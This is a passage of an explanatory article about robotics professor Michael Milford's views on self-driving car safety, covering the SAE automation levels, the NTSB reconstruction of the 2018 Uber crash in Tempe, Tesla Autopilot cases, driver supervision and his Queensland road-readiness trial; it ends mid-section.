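# Michael Milford on self-driving car crashes, safety and regulation

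## Who Michael Milford is and what counts as a self-driving car

Michael Milford is a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane and the director of its Centre for Robotics. He studies how machines can work out where they are, and has applied that research to mining vehicles and road cars. He also explains driverless cars to the Australian public, in a children's book and in articles, interviews and podcasts going back to at least 2016. People use "self-driving" both for cars that need a person to watch the road at every moment and for cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Much of what people say about the safety of self-driving cars depends on which kind they mean.

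### From rat brains to road vehicles

Milford earned a degree in mechanical and space engineering at the University of Queensland in 2002 and a doctorate in 2006, and moved to QUT in 2010, according to Research Data Australia's *Professor Michael Milford*. His doctoral work, under Gordon Wyeth, started from the problem of simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. A robot in an unfamiliar building needs a map to know where it is, but it can only draw the map if it knows where it was when it saw each wall and door, so it has to do both at once. Small errors in its estimate of its own movement add up, and the map becomes less accurate until the robot recognises a place it has already visited and can correct itself.

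Rats navigate very well, so Milford and Wyeth copied aspects of how they do it. RatSLAM, which the two published with a colleague in 2004, is a robot navigation system that imitates the hippocampus, a brain region that keeps track of place. In 2008 they mapped a suburb with one camera and no lasers, which Milford's QUT page describes as a first for camera-only mapping of large areas. SeqSLAM followed in 2012. It is designed to recognise a place even when its appearance has changed greatly, as a street's does between a summer noon and a stormy winter night. A single image is often too poor a match to identify the place, so SeqSLAM compares a run of successive images with runs from an earlier trip. The order of the whole run identifies the place even where each single match is weak.

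Milford said in iMOVE's *Michael Milford*, an interview for an Australian transport research centre, that getting from the first theories to trials on mine sites took about a decade. On roads, many automated cars carry a high-definition map, a detailed and regularly updated record of lanes, signs and signals, and compare it with what their sensors pick up. The comparison goes wrong if the car misjudges its position on the map, and satellite positioning is unreliable between tall buildings and useless in a long tunnel. Milford's current fellowship from the Australian Research Council, worth $2,716,041 and running from 2022 to 2027, pays for work on an alternative to GPS that draws on how animals navigate.

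His title at QUT's robotics centre has changed slightly. QUT listed him as acting director in July 2021. *Professor Michael Milford*, his entry at the Australian Academy of Technology and Engineering (ATSE), which elected him a fellow in 2022, lists him as "joint director". By September 2025, when he won a national prize for mentoring researchers, he was director (QUT, 2025). His speaker's biography for the Australian Shareholders' Association's *Queensland Investor Summit 2026* also lists him as director.

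The ten publications on Milford's 2021 profile all concern navigation and place recognition. He speaks as a specialist on sensors, maps and positioning. His opinion on whether drivers pay attention or what the law should require carries less weight on its own, because on those questions he is a well-informed engineer from a neighbouring field.

### Ties to industry and government

Caterpillar and Ford stand out among Milford's partners. In the iMOVE interview, he said that his group was developing positioning technology with Caterpillar, which makes mining and construction machinery, along with the Queensland government and the research organisation Mining3. The interview is undated but probably predates his QUT profile of July 2021, because he said in it that his children's books had sold in 33 countries, and the profile gives 35. Ford was on the list of collaborators by July 2021. The 2026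 biography credits his team with patented commercial navigation technology for autonomous vehicles, developed with companies like Ford and Caterpillar. His QUT profile of about November 2023 also lists a terrain-detection project with the arms maker Rheinmetall.

QUT names Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads among Milford's key collaborators, and by 2020 he was working on how ready Australian roads were for driverless cars. He is also a chief investigator in a training centre for automated vehicles in rural and remote regions, which has $5 million from the Australian Research Council and $5.2 million from its partners. An undated QUT release lists Ford Australia, the state transport department and the National Transport Commission, which develops national transport law, among those partners. So some of the organisations that make the rules for automated vehicles, and some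 that will have to follow them, help fund research he takes part in.

Milford also has a less visible tie to the motor trade through the MTA Institute of Technology, a training company owned by the Motor Trades Association of Queensland, an employers' body. The Fair Work Commission's *Officer and Related Party Disclosure Statement* (2025), a filing with Australia's workplace regulator, lists $12,000 in remuneration for a Michael Milford as a director of the institute in the year to June 2025. He is not on the association's own board, whose members are listed in the Fair Work Commission's *Financial Report for the year ended 30 June 2025* (2025). According to that report, the association's first aim is to "promote, advance and protect the interest of the motor vehicle industry". Neither filing mentions QUT. The identification of the director as QUT's Milford comes from The Org's *Michael Milford*,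 a page on a website of business profiles, which dates the directorship to July 2018. It is very likely right, since the association is also a partner in the QUT training centre and Milford had interviewed the association's chief executive in February 2018.

If these ties colour what Milford says, his own research is a more plausible source of bias than a stake in the car industry. An industry stake might make a commentator optimistic, but his published remarks lean the other way. In an April release, QUT (2021) quoted him calling map updating "a major challenge to autonomous vehicle adoption everywhere", and presented it as an opportunity for Australia if government and industry worked together. He may well be right about the maps, but his claim also supports funding the kind of work he does.

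### Where his views survive

Milford's own articles are the best evidence of what he thinks, but they need careful reading. *The winners and losers in the race for driverless cars* (Milford and Roberts, 2016) discussed jobs, the drain of researchers from universities to companies, and the deaths that automation might prevent "if the technology works". It appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. In *Driverless cars could create new jobs*, Milford (2018) wrote that the race to market did not mean "we're anywhere near a deployable reality". Most of that article, however, consists of answers from Brett Dale, then chief executive of the motor trades association. Dale hoped that regulators would not "act as barriers to new markets", and a reader who skims could easily attribute that view to Milford, who was more cautious.

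Long interviews come next. In the one with iMOVE, Milford had room to qualify his views. Asked what would be hardest about the switch to autonomous vehicles, he chose "solving the core technological problems" over the mixing of old and new cars on the road. A university release also quotes him directly, but a press office writes it and selects the quotations to promote the university's work. A two-paragraph reaction to a crash, given to reporters within a day, is evidence of his first concerns before investigators had published anything, but it is very little evidence of the cause.

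The podcasts are long and cover the subject widely, but they are hard to use as sources because they circulate as audio with a short description by the producers. A description that mentions "ethics of automation" gives the topic but not his position on it. Apart from brief press comments on particular crashes, the record since 2018 is as follows.

- 7 February 2018: his article with Dale's answers, in The Conversation. An undated radio interview, 2SER's *Will Driverless Cars Transform The Australian Automotive Industry?*, probably belongs to the same weeks.
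- 2018: a first conversation with Zoe Eather, episode 22 of what was then the Smart City Podcast.
- March 2020: a second, by now on the Smart Community Podcast. Eather, in *Autonomous Vehicle Updates, with Michael Milford*, lists high-resolution maps and the contrast between city and highway driving among the topics.
- 8 April 2021: the QUT release on high-definition maps.
- 14 September 2021: a release from QUT (2021) on his illustrated guide to autonomous vehicles for children, in which he pointed to "significant hurdles" behind the hype.
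- 22 April 2022: The King Review's *Professor Michael Milford* (2022), a broadcast interview about governments spending billions on roads while driverless cars approach.
- May, most likely 2022: a third conversation with Eather. Eather, in *Hype and the Autonomous Vehicle, with Michael Milford*, mentions a project on cooperative and highly automated driving that he led, and "a more grounded approach" to developing the vehicles.
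- 11 June 2025: The Random Sample's *Driving Change*, a mathematics podcast, on how the vehicles gather and use data and how close people are to letting go of the wheel. The date comes from Podchaser's *Driving Change* (2025).

No later comment by Milford on driverless cars has turned up, so his public comments on the subject are concentrated between 2018 and 2022. His remarks from those years about what the technology could not yet do refer to the cars of that time.

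### Who has to watch the road

Engineers and regulators classify these vehicles from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The level describes how the car and the human divide the driving, but does not directly measure how well either does it.

| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, or brakes for a moment in an emergency | The human |
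| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The human |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The human, throughout |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in set conditions, and requests a handover when it cannot continue | The car, with a human ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task in set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | The car |
| 5 | Does the whole driving task anywhere a person could drive | The car |

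The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car offers driver assistance. It may steer, accelerate and brake for an hour without a fault, but the human remains the driver and has to notice when it errs. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does the whole driving task while engaged. A Level 3 car has to request a handover, the passing of control from the car to the human, whereas a Level 2 car may give no sign that the human needs to take over.

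Even specialists blur this distinction. SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Level 3 and above, but iMOVE also uses it for partially automated cars in an introduction to the subject.

A Tesla on Autopilot is a Level 2 car. It keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road the whole time. A Waymo taxi is Level 4 because it drives itself, but only in the areas and conditions Waymo has prepared it for. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In *Dmitri Dolgov*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview with Waymo's chief technology officer at the time, the host described its cars carrying members of the public with "no safety driver" and nobody in the driver's seat.

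The Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is harder to classify. SAE classifies a vehicle by what its designers intend, and Uber was developing a system to do the whole driving task, so the car counts as a Level 4 prototype. But the system was unfinished, and Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over if it made a mistake. That driver had much the same job as the owner of a Tesla on Autopilot, so a test vehicle's level alone is not enough to tell who had to watch the road.

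The difference matters in arguments about safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres. If an attentive driver catches 99 out of 100 of these mistakes, the car crashes once in 100,000 kilometres. If the driver grows bored and catches only 90 out of 100, the car crashes once in 10,000 kilometres, even with the same software. With no driver, it crashes once in 1,000 kilometres. A Level 2 car's safety record reflects both the car and its driver, so a good record doesn't show that the car would be safe alone. Likewise, a crash in which a human failed to supervise the car is poor evidence against a driverless taxi, which doesn't rely on a driver to supervise it.

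The remedies also differ. A camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road could help in a Tesla or Uber's test car, but would do nothing in an empty Waymo.

Dale clearly showed the confusion in the 2018 article when he said consumers should know that "complete autonomy is only the refinement of existing applications in vehicles". This is partly true of the sensors and software, but it is wrong about safety, because complete autonomy removes the person who has been catching the mistakes. The same confusion appears in *100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car* (Zheng, 2026), which describes months of daily driving in Queensland in a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system despite its name.

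Milford uses terms loosely in the same way. In the 2018 article he switches between "driverless cars", "autonomous vehicles" and "self-driving cars" without distinguishing them, and he doesn't set out the SAE levels in any of the written sources listed above. The context usually makes his meaning clear. When he wrote that widespread driverless cars were nowhere near deployment, he meant cars without a driver, not the driver assistance that Tesla was already selling.

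## Crashes, fault and the human who is meant to be watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was probably the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car on a public road. Milford commented within about a day, and investigators later used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash, so his comments can be checked against what happened.

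### The first reactions

Gizmodo Australia published comments on the crash from Milford and three other Australian academics. Milford said that companies were testing extensively and that their cars' reliability was "already very good in many, but not all, situations". He added that there are "occasional pathological situations" in which a good decision is nearly impossible, whether a human or a computer is driving. He said it was not yet clear whether such a situation, the autonomy system, or both were to blame for the crash.

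He had used similar language about a year earlier in an interview with the conference organiser RE•WORK, when he called the last rare cases "pathologically difficult" to solve. His example of a dangerous situation was a pedestrian jumping out in front of the car, so it was natural to ask whether Herzberg had also jumped out. His explanations cover only the situation and the machine. He did not mention the safety driver sitting behind the wheel or the company that employed her.

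Hussein Dia, a transport engineer at Swinburne University of Technology, thought the key question for regulators was which companies should be allowed to test on public roads, since some had much more mature software than others. He also objected to police already blaming Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk. Toby Walsh, an artificial intelligence researcher at Data61, wanted a central authority, like the ones that investigate aircraft accidents, to find the causes of each crash and share the lessons with every manufacturer. Zubair Baig, a cyber security lecturer at Edith Cowan University, said rigorous testing in changing road conditions seemed to be lacking.

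### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, took 20 months to investigate the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's logs, its cameras and the safety driver's phone records. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. The distances in this table are calculated from the car's logged speeds.

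| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Software's label for Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle | Radar detected her, and the software placed her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 102 m | Unknown object | Lidar, a laser sensor, picked her up as something new, and the software treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 82 to 52 m | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | The prediction switched between standing still and driving along the next lane |
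| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | The software predicted that she would stay still, then that she would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | She was fully in the car's path, and a one-second pause in braking began |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
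| 0.02 | Less than 0.5 m | | The safety driver turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where Herzberg was going because it was designed to discard the record of an object's earlier movement whenever it changed the object's label. The path of a person walking steadily across a road is easy to predict from a few seconds of positions, but after each new label the software treated Herzberg as a new object with no earlier positions. It also assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

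The pause in braking was deliberate too. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second before braking when a hazard called for more than 7 metres per second squared. In that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the safety driver was supposed to take over. According to the final report, no alert came until the pause was over, when the car was about 4 metres from Herzberg, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described the software as alerting the driver during the pause.

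If braking within the limit still could not prevent a crash when the pause ended, the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Tempe police calculated that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop when the pause began, and it had about 22. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might not have stopped in time, but it would have hit her far more slowly or missed her as she walked on.

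The Volvo had automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber both told investigators that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system active, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic.

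The safety driver looked down about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up again with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that showed the route and let her report events. But her phone was streaming a television show, and the tablet logged no input from her in the last 19 minutes. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds.

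### Which explanation held up

The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The crash was harder to avoid because it was night, she wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she had methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement. But the road was dry and lit, and the car detected her from 110 metres away.

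Milford's second possibility, a fault in the autonomy system, was correct, but his list omitted the most important human and organisational causes. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely reviewed footage from the camera pointed at the driver.

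The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and its choice of probable cause is open to challenge. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argued that the agency correctly described how repetition wears down a driver's attention, then "inexplicably" put the driver first. He has a point, because the NTSB itself called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and a company should expect distraction in a job where it is typical. But this driver had put her phone in the console before she set out and was streaming a programme on it, which is worse than a mind wandering after an hour of boredom. Both she and Uber could have prevented the death, but only Uber could have reduced the risk of another across its fleet.

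Milford was right to withhold judgement on the first day, because early evidence can mislead. In the car's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that a person could see considerably more than the camera had recorded. Even so, others soon reached a better answer. According to International Business Times' *Experts Say Human Driver Could Have Avoided Fatal Uber Accident*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued from the footage that the sensors should have detected Herzberg and that a human driver might have avoided the crash. Milford's comment was accurate, but its caution made it less useful than Dia's.

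Dia's question about who should be allowed to test comes close to what the NTSB eventually recommended. The NTSB asked Arizona to make companies apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and to have experts assess each application. Walsh's proposal also looks sound, since an agency with long experience of aircraft accidents produced the detailed account of this crash. Baig's complaint is harder to judge. Uber had tested a lot, driving that route about 50,000 times, but repeating one loop had not prepared the software for someone crossing in the middle of the block.

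### The trolley problem

Public debate about driverless cars often turns to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the automotive version, the question is whom a car should hit when it can't avoid everyone. Milford told iMOVE that people were right to raise it, but he doubted its value as a guide. He called it "an absolute hypothetical" and said humans are bad at reasoning about those because they know real situations always involve some uncertainty. He would spend a small research budget on making cars so good at detecting people that they never hit anyone.

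The Tempe crash supports Milford's view. The software never weighed one life against another, and for most of the six seconds it had no usable prediction of where Herzberg was going. Better prediction would have helped her, unlike a rule about whom to sacrifice.

Engineers had still made an ethical choice, but long before that night. A car that brakes hard at every object it is unsure about will frighten its passengers and risk rear-end collisions, while one that waits for certainty will sometimes hit a person. Uber chose to wait and relied on the safety driver to intervene if the car waited too long. Milford acknowledged this kind of trade-off in *Robotics, AI and Autonomy*, slides from 2020 or soon after for a talk on military technology: "You can make an entirely safe AV today that is entirely unusable."

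### Why watching is so hard

Neville Stanton, an engineering professor at the University of Southampton, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports of fatal crash involving an autonomous car* that supervising a self-driving car is no easier than driving one. A supervising driver has to monitor both the road and the machine and decide whether to step in, which he compared to sitting beside a learner driver. People are also poor at staying vigilant for long periods.

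The better the car drives, the harder it is for the driver to keep watching. Someone who looks away for two seconds without harm learns that looking away is safe, and the next glance may be longer. After hundreds of uneventful kilometres, the driver has seen almost no evidence that watching matters. Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* made this argument about Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in 2016 with Autopilot engaged. A month earlier, he had credited the system with saving him from a truck and said he hadn't been watching in that direction. The Uber safety driver had completed her route 73 times in autonomous mode.

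A car that makes frequent mistakes may be safer to supervise, although it is tiring, because the driver has good reason to keep watching. In Zheng's Queensland trial of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the University of Queensland (2026) reported more than 500 safety-critical events in just over 100 days, or several a day. Some needed the driver to intervene, and others only exposed a limitation. If a later version cut these events to one a month, the car would be much better, but its driver would probably be much less attentive. Whether the car and driver together would be safer depends on which changed more.

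Driver monitoring is meant to break this link. Sensors check whether the human is paying attention, either by measuring the small forces that hands put on the steering wheel or by pointing a camera at the face and eyes. Wheel sensors are a weak test because a person can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. A camera measures attention more closely, but the system has to respond immediately. Uber had a camera but used it only for occasional reviews afterwards. After the crash, the company added real-time monitoring and brought back the second crew member.

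### Handing over control

A handover can start when the car requests it or when the driver sees the need. The driver then has to look up, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels about 139 metres during a five-second handover.

The time people take to resume control varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at about 113 km/h for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. The car prompted them to take over at irregular intervals, sometimes while they were watching the road and sometimes while they were reading. They typically took about four and a half seconds when watching and about six when reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, in which a real car would have travelled about 800 metres. None of the prompts was urgent and the drivers could take their time, so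 these figures probably overstate how long people need when they hear an urgent alarm. The study also did not test the harder case, in which no alarm sounds.

Both cases occurred on the same drive in Tempe. About 19 minutes before the crash, the Uber car sounded an alert that its system was disengaging, and the safety driver took control three seconds later. At the speed of the crash, the car would travel about 60 metres in that time. If a similar alert had sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg, a driver who responded as quickly would have had about 50 metres left to act. But the software had not identified a hazard, so it did not alert the driver.

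Milford has written about this weakness in positioning systems, though not in drivers. In his slides, he compares two systems. One is good enough to use 99.9 percent of the time but gives no warning when it isn't. The other is good enough only 99 percent of the time but detects 99 percent of its own failures. The first leaves the vehicle acting on bad information 0.1 percent of the time, and the second only 0.01 percent. He adds that the self-checking system is hard to build. It also needs help about 1 percent of the time, so someone or something must be ready to step in. In the same talk, he called remote human operators a "crutch" that works only in some applications and relies on the vehicle recognising when it is in trouble.

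In his other comment on handover, Milford treats it as a sign of immature technology. In February 2019, as he prepared a 1,200-kilometre road trip to test how well automated systems could read Queensland's roads, he said that in some everyday Australian conditions, existing systems either would not engage or handed control back to the driver, QUT (2019) reported. He did not discuss whether the driver would be ready to take over. Ann Williamson of the University of New South Wales had addressed that question in The New Daily's *Driverless cars 'too unsophisticated' to be safe* (2016), saying that drivers sit passively and then have to take over very quickly, which "human beings don't do very well".

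### Tesla and its drivers

No written statement by Milford on the cause of any Autopilot crash, or on driver monitoring, has turned up. The nearest is a slide from the same talk headed "High Profile Incidents and Low Profile Benefits", which links to an article about a lawsuit over an Autopilot death. The heading suggests he thought crashes got more attention than benefits, but does not indicate who he thought was to blame. He told Cardinal (2024), in *'May or may not ever happen'*, that Tesla's approach had a "small but non-zero chance" of achieving full autonomy. He was also a guest on *Getting up to speed with autonomous vehicles* (2025), broadcast on 23 October 2025, after all the appearances listed earlier. The published description covers driver-assistance technology but does not include his opinions.

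Tesla and its critics disagree about the same problem that Uber left unresolved. Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot drove into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. Tesla blamed the driver's inattention and a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier. It argued that liability depends on "a broken promise, and there was none here". Robohub's *Tesla's fatal crash* (2018) criticised this response for its lack of introspection.

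In its 2020 report on Mountain View, the NTSB accepted both of Tesla's facts. The driver had probably been playing a game on his phone, and the damaged cushion made the crash more severe. But the NTSB also found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane, and that Tesla's method of checking the driver's attention through the steering wheel was ineffective and had contributed to the crash.

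In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Tesla argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that he had admitted he was responsible. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned him two-thirds of the blame and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

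Tesla made a similar argument in June 2026, after a Model 3 in Texas left a quiet street and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver-assistance system was reportedly engaged. According to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026), a Tesla vice president said the car had been going 73 miles an hour (117 km/h) and that the driver had manually overridden the system. Police and the federal road safety regulator have opened investigations.

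Tesla's defence should be taken seriously. These are Level 2 cars, so the human is the driver, and the car should normally accelerate when the driver presses the accelerator. A car that ignored the pedal would create other dangers. If Tesla's account of the Texas crash is right, a camera watching the driver's eyes might not have prevented it. The defence is much weaker for Mountain View, where Autopilot was steering and the driver did not override it. Drivers who supervise a machine that rarely fails will predictably stop watching, and Tesla was far better placed than any of them to know that and design for it.

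## How reliable a car must be and how to test it

In his interview with iMOVE around 2019, Milford said that the usual methods in robotics and AI had become "really, really good" but might never reach "a 99.999% reliability level". He added that some researchers were looking to biology for better methods, as he had done with RatSLAM. He wanted pedestrian detection to be "rock-solid safe", an even stricter goal.

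He gave no unit for the 99.999 percent, and without one the standard could be strict or lax. If, for example, it means one miss in every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian, a car that meets 100 pedestrians a day would miss one every 1,000 days on average, or a little under three years. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would miss one a day. If the figure applies to camera images instead, a camera taking ten images a second would produce an error about every 2 hours and 47 minutes. One bad image may do no harm, because the next arrives a tenth of a second later. But errors tend to come in runs, as they did in Tempe, because whatever caused the first error is still in front of the car.

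Reliability can also be measured by distance. A car that is 99.999 percent reliable per kilometre fails about once every 100,000 km. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have about one injury crash per 430,000 km, according to benchmark figures from Waymo. If "failure" meant an injury crash, the car would have about four times as many of them as the average human driver. Milford was talking about the methods inside the car, so he probably meant 99.999 percent of images or encounters, but this isn't clear from the interview.

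### Why mileage is slow proof

Driving cannot prove that a car will never hit anyone. It can only put an upper limit on how often that happens, and for deaths the distance needed is enormous because deaths are rare. Human drivers in America average close to one death per 160 million km (100 million miles). If a system causes deaths at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance that it covers D kilometres without one is e^(−rD). That chance falls to 5 percent when rD reaches about 3, which at the human rate takes about 480 million km. A system at least as deadly as human drivers would have at most a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death.

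A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would take about six and a half years to cover the distance. A single death along the way, even one that no driver could have prevented, would raise the requirement to about 760 million km. The calculation also assumes the car stays the same throughout, but companies change their software often, and a new version may have new faults.

Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting less severe crashes. For a benchmark of one injury crash per 430,000 km, a car needs only about 1.3 million km without an injury crash to reach the same confidence. The method's weakness is that it assumes a car with few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones. A car could handle thousands of ordinary hazards well and still fail badly in an edge case, a rare situation that its designers did not plan for.

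### Milford's road trial in Queensland

Another approach is to break driving into separate tasks and measure each one. Milford did this on a 1,200-kilometre road trip that he was preparing in February 2019. A person drove an electric Renault Zoe around south-east Queensland throughout, while its sensors recorded the road. Milford called the AI "our ultimate back-seat driver" in QUT's *Queensland road trip set to test Artificial Intelligence on real Aussie roads* (2019). He explained in Roads Online's *Robot road-trip* that his team processed the recordings afterwards on powerful computers. He also said that safety was "not the focus" of the study, which examined what the software could detect and how roads might be changed to help it.

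He already expected trouble on rural roads, many of which have no centre line. A human driver imagines the line and keeps left of it, but crosses it freely to get around an obstacle. He thought doing the same would be very hard for an autonomous car. In early tests, the software had mistaken paint spilled from a truck for a lane marking.

The car carried three forward-facing cameras, a 360-degree camera, a lidar on the roof and satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres. It collected about 20 terabytes of data over three months, according to iMOVE's *Autonomous vehicles and Australian roads*. The table gives the main results from iMOVE's *Road Infrastructure Readiness Study* (2020), a summary of the project.

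| Task | Result without an annotated map |
|---|---|
| Detecting road signs | About 40% by day and 20% at night |
| Detecting lane lines, on bends of up to 30 degrees | About 75% by day and 85% at night |
| Detecting traffic lights | About 68% on arterial roads |
| Working out the car's position from cameras | Within 10 metres 95% of the time by day and 55% at night |
| Working out the car's position from lidar | Within 1 metre 72 to 80% of the time |

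For every 100 real signs in daylight, the software found about 40 and made about 120 false or wrongly classified detections, so three out of four detections were wrong. At night, nine out of ten were wrong. The traffic-light test was easier than real driving because the software only had to find the light, not tell whether it was red or green. Even so, it mistook railway signals and service-station displays for traffic lights.

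The lane-line software could fill in short gaps and faded sections, but it performed poorly at intersections. Cracks, water and traces of old markings also caused errors. The camera-based positioning matched each image against images recorded earlier, so it performed poorly in the dark and in the country, where there are fewer landmarks. An error of 10 metres is about the width of three lanes, whereas the project aimed for accuracy of a few centimetres, according to *How Automated Vehicles will Interact with Road Infrastructure*, a summary by Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies.

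The 40 percent figure is a poor guide to the cars on sale in 2019. The team had adapted open-source software, and in its final report, quoted by iMOVE, it attributed most of the failures to "the limitations of our approach", above all the small amount of training. A commercial product from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras, did much better in an Austroads study from October 2019, finding 99 percent of the speed signs that human surveyors had found on a sample of roads. But when the toll-road company Transurban drove seven commercial vehicles over 5,500 km of Queensland motorways, they misread or failed to read electronic speed signs 65 percent of the time on open roads and 95 percent in tunnels. iMOVE reported both studies alongside Milford's.

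### The case for local maps

In the trial, giving the software a map marked with the positions of signs raised its success rate from about 40 percent to between 95 and 97 percent, depending on the project summary. For traffic lights, the rate rose to about 98 percent. With the map, the software no longer has to search the whole image for anything that might be a sign. The map shows where to look and what should be there, so the software can dismiss the service-station display.

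The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for its size is weak. The team's test of signs with the map used a sample of only 255, compared with 29,940 for the camera alone by day. The test also depended on the map being right, so it could not show how the car would behave if a road crew had moved a sign the day before. Transurban found that the digital maps in its commercial vehicles were sometimes wrong.

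Milford knew that outdated maps were the main difficulty. When the project ended, he said that maps would probably need real-time updates on temporary obstructions and road changes, which cars would have to receive instantly. He developed this into a proposal in the April release from QUT (2021). He said that European mapping products did not recognise signs and infrastructure unique to Australia, and that existing maps lacked links to information about changes such as road works. Positioning was "arguably not yet reliable enough" in tunnels and heavy rain. A more detailed map could make matters worse there, because a car that had misjudged its position would rely on the wrong lanes and signs.

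Milford proposed that mapping companies, positioning services and governments share information. Road agencies would report roadworks and closures, vehicles might report what they detected, and governments would oversee privacy. He thought a working prototype was possible within two years if development began immediately. The plan is sensible for changes that road agencies know about. It would help less with a fallen tree or a crew that puts out cones without telling anyone, so a car would still have to detect when its map was wrong.

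The alternative is to change the roads. Milford's project found that cars with lidar and a high-definition map might need only minimal changes to physical infrastructure. Cars without them would probably need more uniform signs, better lighting, and clearer lines through intersections and roadworks. Almost every major developer used lidar and maps at the time, and iMOVE counted only one manufacturer, evidently Tesla, that used neither.

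### A Tesla in everyday traffic

Seven years later, researchers at the University of Queensland found many of the same weaknesses in a Tesla they drove every day. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes a small neighbourhood bridge where the car weaved from side to side almost every time. The driver had to intervene in more than 90 percent of encounters with school zones and other time-restricted speed limits. Once, the car slowed to a school-zone limit in the evening, when the limit did not apply. At a railway crossing, the driver braked hard because the car might otherwise have stopped on the tracks behind another vehicle.

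The total of more than 500 safety-critical events comes to about five a day, but Zheng did not give the distance driven, so we can't work out a failure rate per kilometre. Five events a day would be one every 4 km if the car covered 20 km a day, or one every 20 km if it covered 100 km. The total also mixes dangerous moments with misreadings that threatened nobody, and the same bridge on the way home can add to it every day. A nervous driver will intervene more often than a relaxed one, and nobody can know how many of the interventions prevented a crash. There is also no comparable count for human drivers, and a passenger who noted every late brake and misread sign by an ordinary driver would record many too.

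Regardless of any of this, the car did not complete a single trip without intervention in more than 100 days. That is strong evidence that it could not have worked as a driverless car on those roads, however well it worked as driver assistance.

Zheng also argued that most of the incidents were everyday situations rather than edge cases, and that clearer markings and more consistent signs would prevent some of them. Milford's project made a similar recommendation for cars without lidar or maps. Queensland's transport department sponsors Zheng's chair and led Milford's project, so neither professor is completely independent on the question of what the state should build. But better markings would also help human drivers, so the spending would be easy to defend even if the cars improve faster than the roads.

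### The "moment of reckoning"

Milford gave his fullest assessment of the industry in SBS's *Tough road ahead*, a news agency story. The story is undated, but it says Argo AI, a driverless-car company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had closed in the previous three months. Argo closed in late October 2022, so the story appeared no later than January 2023.

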